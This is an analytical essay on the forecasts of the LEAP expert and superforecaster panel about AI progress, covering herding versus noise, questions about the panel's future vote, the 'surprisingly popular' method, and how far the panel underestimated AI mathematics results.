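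The institute's summary gives no interquartile ranges, but experts came to agree more on the most likely outcome. The share who gave their highest probability to level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, as one would expect if superforecasters had read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them. But imitation can't explain all of the movement. Superforecasters ended slightly above 7.86, the experts' first forecast, so they did more than copy it. The experts also raised their forecasts, although the other two groups had given lower ones, so any pull from the published results would have been downwards. The obvious alternative explanation is nine months of AI progress.

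Some influence is still possible. If news raised both groups by 0.20, the superforecasters' remaining rise of 0.19 would have closed about half of the original gap, similar to the move of a little over halfway on Estimize. But the numbers would look the same if superforecasters had started out too sceptical and had more to learn from the news.

The written reasons could help to settle this, since people sometimes name what changed their minds. The summary of the eighth wave reports the shift but not the reasons. In other waves, the institute's published reasons cite historical trends, company valuations and the spread of AI agents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains two of his forecasts. For driverless taxis, he started from Waymo's figures and a Goldman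 Sachs analysis. On a mathematics question, he gave the most weight to a public statement by Demis Hassabis. Other people's forecasts clearly affected his own, but they reached him through the press.

### Separating influence from noise and news

A single survey shows how much people disagree at one moment. A repeated panel also shows who changed their forecasts, which can rule out some explanations for a shift in the median that are hard to exclude on Metaculus, such as new forecasters joining.

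People who move towards the group's average may not have been influenced by it, though. Suppose panellists' settled views about an AI date have a standard deviation of eight years, and each answer also includes a random error with a standard deviation of six years. Their answers then have a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10 years. A panellist whose first answer was 20 years later than the average will on average be only 12.8 years later the second time, because part of the first answer was random error. A researcher who followed only the outliers might mistake this for herding.

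The spread of the whole group's answers can distinguish wobble from a shift in settled views. With wobble alone, some answers move outwards as others move inwards, so the standard deviation stays at ten years. If panellists had also moved their settled views 36% of the way towards a published average, it would fall to about 7.9 years.

LEAP can also look for signs of herding because it often asks each person for a range as well as a central forecast. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. If every expert moved their central forecast halfway towards the average but kept an equally wide range, the variance from disagreement would fall to a quarter of its old value and make up about 21% of the new total. News that made the future clearer should usually narrow people's own ranges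 too. If disagreement shrinks while individual ranges stay wide, that suggests herding, though it doesn't prove it, because a widely reported fact can bring central forecasts together without making anyone more certain.

Dropout can distort these comparisons, as it can in the tournament. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the repeated question are about two-thirds of those who took part in the early waves.

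### Forecasting how the panel will vote

Some AI questions have no obvious authority to settle them, so the institute uses the panel's own opinion. In the eighth wave, it asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that beats a strong professional at nearly all economically useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

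The 2050 date assumes that the panel reaches agreement before 2100, and the median expert gave a 20% chance that it would not. Without that assumption, the probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. Experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional 50% date is roughly 2057. Both dates also include the time the panel needs to recognise AGI once it exists.

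In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, explained it in detail. Within a month of publication, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

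Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, since some people will always disagree. The expert's best answer depends on what the institute asks and how it scores the reply.

| What the institute asks | Expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 20% |
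| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 20% |
| The share of the panel that will choose "rapid", scored by squared error | 29% |
| The same share, scored by absolute error | 15% |

The institute asked for the share and scores it by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two possible shares, 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%. Reporting 29% as the probability of rapid progress would overstate the expert's belief, which is 20%, by almost half.

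The published 23% is weak evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is, because the implied probability also depends on how they expect the panel to answer in each case. If experts expect a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and a share b otherwise, an average answer of r implies a probability of (r − b)/(a − b).

| Share expected if progress is rapid | Share expected otherwise | Probability implied by an answer of 23% |
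|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 15% | 11% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |

The original wording was right only in the first row, where everyone on the panel recognises what happened. It is also uncertain whether panellists did this calculation. The question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted answering a different question from the one on the form. The 23% is probably a mixture of forecasts of the vote and plain probabilities.

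Bouchard also argued that the scenarios could act as an anchor. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters at the time expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no matching option and might have seen the moderate scenario as the natural middle.

### What such questions reward

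The main argument for asking panellists to forecast a future vote is that the institute can score their forecasts by counting the votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, who helps to run LEAP, adds that the format separates a panellist's own opinion from their view of what the others think. His example is a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens, but can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say.

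This differs from the reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded people for predicting what other groups believed at the time. The panel will vote in 2030 after seeing what AI has done, so an engineer who knows about an unreleased breakthrough has a reason to use that knowledge if the breakthrough will be obvious to the other panelists by then.

Still, the format rewards knowledge of the panel as well as knowledge of AI. As titotal points out, one person may answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will recognise it, while another may give the same answer because they think panellists choose at random. When the outcome is the panel's opinion, its last published opinion is direct evidence, even if it contains no information about AI. A forecaster who expects colleagues to change their minds slowly should therefore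 move towards the published figure. On a question about a benchmark score, that move would be justified only if the panel knew something the forecaster didn't.

titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, and adding one or two questions about the panel that the institute can score. The direct answers would show what experts believe, and the scored questions would give them a reason to think carefully.

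### Finding hidden knowledge in guesses about others

Guesses about other people's answers are more useful when the survey also collects each person's own answer. In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to combine the two. People answer a question and estimate how many others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. It can select a minority's answer over the majority's when the minority knows something important. Pivoting, which corrected the numerical forecasts in the earnings example, relies on the same comparison.

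Suppose an AI laboratory plans to release a new system this year, and at first experts think it equally likely to be on time or late. If it is going to be late, 40% of experts will see signs of a delay. If it is going to be on time, 10% will see misleading signs of one. An expert who has seen signs puts the probability of a delay at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% and answers "late". An expert who hasn't seen any puts it at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 40% and answers "on time".

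The experts then guess what share of people will answer "on time". They know the share will be 90% if the system is on time and 60% if it is late. Experts who have seen no signs expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Those who have seen signs expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

| What will happen | Experts who answer "on time" | Average guess of that share | Majority's answer | Surprisingly popular answer |
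|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is late | 60% | 73% | On time (wrong) | Late (right) |
| The system is on time | 90% | 77% | On time (right) | On time (right) |

The method works here because each expert's guess is a weighted average of the two possible shares, so it lies between 60% and 90%. The actual share is below every guess if the system will be late and above every guess if it will be on time.

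As with pivoting, organisers have to collect both answers before showing experts the panel's results. If experts first saw that 60% of the panel had answered "on time", nearly everyone would guess about 60%, and the gap that reveals the delay would disappear.

The method also depends on people having a reasonable idea of how common the evidence would be in each case, which is hard to judge for AI in 2040. If nobody has seen signs of a delay, the method cannot distinguish the two answers. LEAP's scenario question collected only one of the two inputs the method needs, because panellists forecast other people's votes without stating their own view. It also asked about opinions in 2030, whereas the method needs the opinions people hold now.

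### A shared error about mathematics

In the second wave, the institute asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

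On 20 November 2026, about 14 months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that two organisations responsible for the proof-checking software and its library endorsed it the next day.

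The panel's forecasts have not resolved, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has called the proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). For the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, the institute decided to award the prize seven years after publication. The low forecasts for 2030 may have partly reflected these rules, as Mayland suggested, and could still turn out to be reasonable.

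The 2040 forecast leaves much more time for the formalities, so it is better evidence of what experts expected of AI. A straight line between the medians for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about mid-2037. The prize rules add at least two years, so the typical expert expected the proof in about 2035, some nine years later than it came. If the Clay institute accepts the proof by 2040, the 60% forecast will have been on the correct side of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.16.

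Independent answers could not have fixed this, because averaging does not remove a bias that forecasters share. The panel answered the question two months before the institute published any of its results, so nobody could have copied the panel's median.

The experts had much the same evidence. Only one problem had been solved in 25 years, and AI systems had not solved any on this scale. Todd, who gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. As in the AI Impacts survey, some people who knew more may also have been missing from the responses. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who responded. The institute gives their responses extra weight, but this can't add what the non-respondents knew.

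The panel underestimated AI progress on questions from both before and after its results became public. In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by 2030. By Todd's account, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In the fourth wave, the first after publication, the median expert forecast a score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached this score soon after the survey closed.

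Early in 2025, Hassabis said publicly that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Largely because of Hassabis's statement, Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and he was surprised that the panel had not given it more weight. A panellist who reasoned as he did and then moved halfway towards a displayed median of 60% would have entered 70%, and the survey would have lost part of a good forecast. Hiding the median would have preserved the 80%, but a few such answers hardly move a median of hundreds, whereas sharing the reason behind them might have moved it.
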